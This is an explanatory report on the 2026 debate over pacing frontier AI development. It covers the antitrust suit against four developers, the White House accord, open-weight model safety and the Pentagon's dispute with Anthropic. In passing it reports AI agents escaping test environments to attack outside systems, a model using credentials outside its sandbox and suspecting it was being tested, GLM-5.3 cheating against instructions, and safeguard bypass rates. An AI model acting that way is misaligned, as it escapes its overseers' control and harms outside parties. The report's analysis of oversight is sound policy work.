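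## The 2026 attempt to slow down together

Competitor clauses let each frontier developer wait for its rivals to become more careful. In September 2026, the leaders of four of these developers said publicly that AI development should slow down. Six days later, customers sued all four, alleging an illegal agreement.

### From the July incident to the first pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked outside computer systems. That month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the automation of AI research. They warned that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder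 of Anthropic.

This is direct evidence that frontier developers feel the pressure described by the race-to-the-bottom model, because some of the signatories help to run the companies. However, the signatories did not name any safety work that a company had dropped because of a rival. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, which is less than asking for a slowdown.

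On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The pause affected GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, which it then released to a limited group of users. In mid-September, OpenAI's largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold while the company built new safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

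### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July incident. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents behaving the same way could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

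Amodei thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous AI might behave. He now believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they should stop training models.

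He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models, not just the finished product.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
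3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

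Embedded evaluators at every company could make a slowdown easier to sustain by showing rivals whether the others were keeping to it, though the evaluators do not themselves slow a company down. They could also make a company's promise to slow down convincing enough for rivals to follow, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

Three rivals replied to Amodei on the same day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

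Altman's promise was the only specific commitment of the three. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk also rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

On September 18, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

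The suit relies on the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Section 1 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Each of these requires at least two parties, so a company that decides by itself to slow down does not violate that section. The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to each company doing so on its own for safety reasons, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

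In the two-developer example, a developer that tests without an agreement, which is clearly lawful, loses half its income if its rival keeps cutting testing. Both would do better if both tested, but they may need an agreement to do so, and that agreement could break the law.

American courts judge such agreements in two ways. Under the "rule of reason", a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Other agreements, such as price-fixing and plain limits on output, are illegal "per se", meaning the court doesn't consider their benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output. In that case, even a compelling safety argument would probably not make it legal. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together while each set its own development schedule, but that would not guarantee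 a slowdown.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price, saying that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The plaintiffs in the AI case make the same point, writing that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

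There is a good reason for the rule. If every leading company delays its next model, none loses customers to the others and all save money on training. Customers and judges would find it hard to tell whether the companies had delayed for safety or for profit.

The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since rivals who separately reach similar decisions do not break this law. Their evidence, as news outlets describe it, is mostly public and consists of the essay, the replies and the July statement, in which employees asked for government help that the plaintiffs consider lawful. But Amodei also wrote that, while laws were pending, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The day after the essay appeared, Altman said that OpenAI did not need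 to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work on safety assurance. Both remarks are closer to what the plaintiffs allege, although working on common standards is not the same as agreeing to slow down.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and move its part to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on October 27 (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate the company's claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement. The suit may discourage cooperation even if it fails. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, which gives company lawyers a reason to advise against further talks.

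### Trump, China and the White House accord

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. He asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had said at a recent hearing that he would never exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and asked why industry leaders wanted rules that could bankrupt them. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

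Chinese state media criticised the proposal for a different reason. China Daily compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance. The conflict was real, since Amodei supported keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China even as he proposed cooperating with it.

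On September 29, Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign. The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight:

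- controls that monitor what a model can do and prevent it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also does not establish a common auditor or a standard way of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, which could give auditors the same reason to be lenient that vehicle emissions inspectors have.

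None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write industry standards, so the government has encouraged rivals to discuss safety. But a voluntary accord cannot exempt them from the Sherman Act if they discuss slowing down.

### What the companies had done by December

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on October 1. It described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment, and a central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a written, evidence-based argument that a model is safe, and a review before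 the model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

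In these arrangements, one company adopted a safety practice and a rival followed, but the arrangements are weaker than the original promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Competition therefore limits what the evaluators can see. A rival that wants to know whether Anthropic is slowing down also has to rely on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

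In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement;
- measures to pace the frontier.

A law would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a limit set by Congress are not making an agreement with one another. It would also bind companies that never answered Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that a legislator could define a risk report well enough to stop an unwilling company from turning it into a formality.

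Amodei also explained how he thinks a race to the top works. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that once a few do, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

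The companies have not stopped releasing models. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model in early December, and Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That improvement is consistent with pacing as Amodei defined it. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests is a less reliable guide to its behaviour in use.

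Releases may also be a poor measure of the race. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse, but a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one, which is the process that worried Amodei. Rivals would also find it harder to tell how far ahead the company was, which would make it harder to slow down together, as in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

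### Can a company stop alone?

OpenAI paused twice although no law or agreement required it to, which seems to contradict the claim that competition makes it impossible for a developer to stop alone. It remained one of the leading developers afterwards. The simplest race models assume that a developer would lose most of its customers if it delayed by a few weeks. If that had been true for OpenAI, it would have had a much stronger reason not to pause.

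But the two pauses lasted about four weeks in total, and the first covered only some of the company's training. They show that a leading company can lose a few weeks without falling behind. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, which would give rivals far more time to take the lead.

Each pause also followed a failure to contain OpenAI's own models. Continuing after such a failure is riskier for the company itself, because another escape could damage its systems, bring lawsuits and lead governments to intervene. OpenAI could therefore have paused out of self-interest, so the pauses are weak evidence about whether it would stop to prevent harm that fell mainly on strangers.

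This second explanation fits the evidence better, but OpenAI's behaviour changed between the two incidents. In July, its agents attacked outside systems, and the company announced a partial pause weeks later. In September, a model gained only limited internet access, and OpenAI almost immediately stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It then adopted permanent rules that slow its releases. The first incident seems to have led the company to respond faster, even though the second was less serious.

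A better test would be a case where a company paused before having an accident of its own while a rival kept going. Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the July incident had happened to it, but that day he committed Anthropic to letting evaluators in, not to pausing.

### Who would gain from a slower race

Critics suspected that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. It did so on November 19, in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. A reputation for caution may have helped attract investors. Altman had said on the day of the essay that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" given concerns about safety.

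However, a voluntary slowdown among the leaders would not protect them from cheaper rivals. If a follower is three months behind and the leaders halve their speed, the follower draws level in six months, because it makes six months' progress while the leaders make three. Open-weight developers are only months behind, so a slowdown would give them time to catch up.

The leading developers would gain if the slowdown also restrained those behind them, and several of Amodei's proposals could do this. He supports limits on China's access to advanced chips, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better one's output. A law requiring audits and embedded evaluators could also cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one. Nadella supported independent evaluation but wanted both closed and open-source models to thrive, and said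 that a handful of companies must not control the technology.

Amodei's warnings can be true even if they are self-interested. The employees who signed the July statement described the same pressure before he published his plan, and OpenAI's September incident happened a week after he published it. Suspicion of self-interest matters more in deciding who should write the rules, because leading companies could choose precautions that they already take and that their smaller competitors cannot afford.

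## Late entrants, startups and open-weight developers

A company that is behind has more customers to win and less to lose, so it may take more risks. However, Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment found only weak evidence that people who fall behind take more risks.

The AI developers trailing the leaders differ a lot from one another. xAI started late but had plenty of money. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai release their models' weights for anyone to use. Startups mostly build on other companies' models.

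### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) allows a rough comparison of AI companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. The reviewers could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where A is 4 and F is 0.

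| Company | Owner's country | Grade, late 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
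| xAI | United States | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

Company size explains little of this ranking. Anthropic came first although it is much younger and smaller than Google, and Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, scored almost the same as the far smaller Z.ai.

A company's position in the race fits the safety grades better. The three companies with the highest grades also had the most capable models in October, according to an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI (summarised in Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Leaders have more money for safety staff and more to lose from a scandal. But their standards still slipped, and the reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause.

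A company's country is hard to separate from its position in the race, because all three leaders are American. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, but xAI, which is American, scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. The reviewers attributed those two Chinese companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has strict rules.

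The ranking also depends on how much companies disclose. The five that answered the survey took the top five places, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company's leaders endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so the index partly rewards agreement with its publisher. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. These objections weaken comparisons between companies with similar scores, but they can't easily explain the gap between 2.66 and 0.33.

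### xAI: late, rich and permissive

Elon Musk founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023, years after its main rivals started. In February 2025 the company published a draft safety framework that covered only future models, then missed its own deadline for finishing the draft. That July it released Grok 4 without the safety test report that leading rivals usually publish with a major model. A day earlier, Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for not publishing a report, and the company published one in August, along with a finished framework.

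The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the framework was weak because it didn't link dangerous test results to release decisions. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The company also didn't test whether its models could speed up AI research, which its American rivals treat as a serious risk.

In the last days of 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok often produced the images and posted them publicly. xAI had already advertised a "spicy" setting for sexual images and videos, so Grok's permissiveness was partly a selling point, while the people in the photographs suffered the harm.

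xAI's first response, on January 9, 2026, was to restrict image generation on X to paying subscribers, which limited the abuse but also made the feature a reason to subscribe. About five days later, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images, and the European Commission opened a case later that month. The main changes therefore came within about two weeks, while governments were blocking or investigating the product. This resembles the Cruise case, in which losing permission to operate mattered more than fines.

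xAI may have released Grok 4 before publishing its tests, and competed on permissiveness, because it was behind. But Meta was also trying to catch up, and its safety grade rose while xAI's fell. xAI could afford a larger safety team, and Musk has long said that he wants fewer restrictions on what Grok will say. The owner's preferences may therefore matter as much as the company's competitive position, though one company's record is not enough to separate their effects.

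### What Chinese developers test and publish

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published full safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's index. All three got an F for risk assessment, and the reviewers described their approach to the most extreme risks as passively following government guidance. The reviewers credited Z.ai with being more open than its Chinese peers and with some ability to respond to incidents. Alibaba disclosed more about its models' tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek received no such credit. The index does not cover Moonshot.

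Outside testers have filled some of the gap for Z.ai, whose GLM models have led open-weight models in cybersecurity. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and hazardous biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The evaluation company Irregular then tested its successor, GLM-5.3, on 13 simulated cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the model repeatedly copied code from memory after Irregular had explicitly told it not to.

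Anthropic also examined GLM-5.3, and its researchers bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI and Irregular reached similar conclusions about how readily GLM models help with attacks.

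### Which safeguards survive release

Even a careful open-weight developer loses most of its control over a model by publishing it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The table shows the difference.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
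| Monitoring users and filtering dangerous requests | Applies to everyone, because all requests pass through the developer's systems | Works only on services whose operators choose to use it |
| Banning a user | Cuts off access | The user can run a private copy |
| Training the model to refuse | Users can try to talk the model round | Anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away |
| Fixing or withdrawing a faulty model | Reaches everyone at once | Old copies stay in circulation |

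DeepSeek cannot withdraw or update copies of its models that other people have downloaded. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT within days, and Waymo can correct a fault in its whole fleet with a software update.

The precautions a developer takes before release are the most likely to last. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, though this is difficult for hacking, which relies on ordinary programming skills. It can also hold back the weights of its most dangerous models. Testing before release matters more for an open-weight developer because the developer cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

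Z.ai has a commercial incentive to spend less on safeguards, because another company can host the same model without them and may attract customers who dislike refusals. Attacks that use the model also harm strangers, who may never find out which copy the attacker used.

Openness has safety benefits too. AISI uses open weights for some of its research, and a hospital or bank can run an open model without sending private data to the developer. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the platform defended itself with open models because it could not get access to closed models that were capable enough, according to the technology executive Philip Rathle, quoted in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*.

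The same abilities can help attackers exploit a known flaw before users are protected. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. In October 2026, after a wave of serious security flaws came to light, Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He thought the strain on emergency security teams might be a sign that the system was working, as more people were helping to patch software.

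### How far behind open models are

How much harm an open model adds depends partly on how long after the leaders it arrives. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 its lag was 93 days, because the lag grows each day until a better open model appears.

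Epoch AI's comparison covers only cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March and 162 for GPT-5.5 in April. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models, general ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
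| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, general ability | 177 days |

The estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show a steady trend. On AISI's own tests, the gap was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed. The true gap may be wider than any of these figures, because companies also have stronger unreleased models. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put an earlier Moonshot model at least four months behind and probably six, because he thought it did better on benchmarks than in practice. He also pointed out that each month now brings more progress than it used to, so a shorter gap in time need not mean a smaller gap in ability.

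### What a free rival does to the leader

A free rival model makes it harder for a leading developer to afford testing. Suppose the leader spends 300 training a model that earns 100 a month until a free model matches it, and nothing afterwards. If the free model arrives eight months after the leader's planned launch, the leader can spend two extra months on testing, sell for six months and still make a profit of 300. If the free model arrives after four months, the same delay leaves only two months of sales, and the leader loses 100. Without the extra testing, it would have made a profit of 100.

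The example assumes that the free rival's release date doesn't depend on the leader's. If the rival is trained mainly on the leader's output, its training can't start until the leader releases, so testing postpones the leader's income without shortening the period in which it earns. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot used Claude's output in this way, but that this explains only part of Kimi K3's quality. The real cost of delay therefore probably falls between the two cases.

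A free rival model can also weaken developers' reason to rush, because an early lead is worth less if customers will soon be able to switch to the free model. Choi and colleagues recommended public support for open models for this reason. Whether this effect outweighs the first depends on how many customers switch.

Many companies are moving some of their work from closed models to cheaper open-weight ones. The British finance company Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews. Cybernews also reports that nearly six in ten senior executives surveyed by the consulting firm Capgemini planned to use more cheap open models. In a recent week, Chinese developers' models processed 73% of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers to many models, according to UA.News'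 *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*.

Usage is a poor guide to income, however. Closed models received 96% of what OpenRouter's customers spent on models between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The largest open models also have free weights but are expensive to run. One recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more specialised chips, so most users have to pay someone to host it.

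If a free model without safeguards will match Claude in six months, Claude's safeguards can only delay criminals from getting a dangerous ability. Anthropic used such a delay when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before an open model with similar abilities appeared, according to Fasano and colleagues. With a shorter delay, defenders can fix fewer flaws before criminals get those abilities.

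Once released, a free model may also give the leading developer grounds to relax its own safeguards. GLM-5.3 looks like the kind of release that OpenAI's competitor clause describes.

Open releases also put pressure on governments. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that after Kimi K3 appeared in July, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States should not slow AI development with excessive regulation. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reports that Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school thought such models could lead the government to question its pre-release reviews of American models. A trailing developer can therefore weaken safety at leading developers without intending to.

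### Start-ups and their partners

Start-ups have less money for safety than larger companies, but they often depend on those companies, which can make demands of them. For *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed more than 200 AI start-ups before ChatGPT was released. They found that 58% had written ethical principles for AI. Start-ups were more likely to have them if they shared data with large technology companies, had been affected by privacy law, or had raised money from institutional investors after the earliest funding stage.

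Principles are easy to write, so the survey also covered expensive decisions, such as discarding training data or turning down business. Start-ups that shared data with large technology companies, and those with experience of European privacy law, were more likely to have made such decisions. This suggests that partners and regulators can raise standards at small companies, but doesn't prove it, because careful start-ups may find it easier to attract large partners.

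The survey covered ethics in handling data, not dangerous capabilities, and start-ups now have different suppliers. A company that built its product on a closed model in 2023 had to accept the developer's terms and filters, whereas one that downloads an open-weight model has no supplier monitoring its use and has to add its own safeguards. Irregular advises companies to check how reliably such a model follows restrictions before giving it more access or independence, but a start-up short of cash may postpone this work.

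Customers could reward safer start-ups if they could compare models' safety. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index for this purpose on December 1. It measures how well models refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. The index tests models as their developers released them, so customers cannot use it to check whether a start-up has since removed a model's refusals.

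### Do safety warnings protect the leaders?

Some critics think leading developers exaggerate the dangers of AI to burden smaller rivals with rules. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulations that would damage startups. A month later, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

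Anthropic replied that it had supported exempting small companies, as California's SB 53 does by placing its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This reply addresses the charge about start-ups better than the one about open models. Cybernews reported that Anthropic's head of international business said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Restricting those models would remove some of Claude's cheapest competitors.

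Anthropic's warning serves its own interests, but the main factual claims do not depend on its word. AISI, which sells no models, found that open models were catching up in cybersecurity and that their refusals barely hindered its tests. These findings support the warning but do not show that restrictions are the right response, since the same models also help defenders and lower prices.

A developer that earns far less than $500 million can still release the weights of a model useful for serious cyberattacks, and a revenue threshold that protects start-ups would exempt it too.

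## Military purchasing: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Large customers can raise standards at AI start-ups, as the survey by Bessen, Impink and Seamans suggests, but they can also demand fewer safeguards. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded this of AI developers in 2025.

The Pentagon can put the same condition in every contract it signs, while a person who dislikes a chatbot's safeguards can only switch to another chatbot. The Pentagon limited the restrictions any developer could place on military use, whereas aviation regulators set a minimum level of safety for every manufacturer. If one capable developer accepted these limits, the Pentagon could do without the others.

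### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic allowed it to be used to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. The Pentagon raised no security concerns about these limits and, after 18 months of vetting, cleared Anthropic for top secret work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In mid-2025 the Pentagon agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

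That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He objected to mass surveillance partly because he thought AI made it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

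In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24, the day Anthropic released the safety policy that dropped the company's promise to pause. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept the clause.

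Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from certain government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 4, the Pentagon notified Anthropic that it had designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The same morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close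 here."

### What rivals agreed to

Other AI developers accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

As written, OpenAI's limits look at least as strict as Anthropic's. In July 2026 OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make "high-stakes automated decisions" (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Anthropic had not insisted on the third limit.

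If both accounts are right, the Pentagon accepted many of the limits from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's limits rule out only what the law already forbids. The Pentagon could then still use the technology for a new kind of surveillance if its lawyers judged it legal, which Anthropic's limits would have prohibited. Amodei's "safety theater" remark fits this explanation, but he was describing a competitor. Another is that the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic's public resistance than to the limits.

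Outsiders would struggle to check whether the military follows either company's limits. Anthropic could not see the requests the Pentagon sent to Claude and had no technical way to enforce its rules on them. A developer that negotiates strict terms therefore cannot easily show the public that those terms work better than a rival's weaker ones.

Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

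### The case for letting officials decide

Trump and Hegseth argued that the elected president, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's management. Commanders also need to know that a system will work during an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits.

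Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions, so Anthropic did not dispute that principle. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose. The disagreement was therefore mainly about who would decide on such uses in future.

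The government's argument is stronger against the surveillance limit than against the weapons limit. Congress can settle the political question of how far the state may monitor its citizens, but the developer may know more than the buyer about the technical question of whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. Even on surveillance, though, the government's own lawyers initially decide what counts as "lawful", and technology can change faster than Congress acts.

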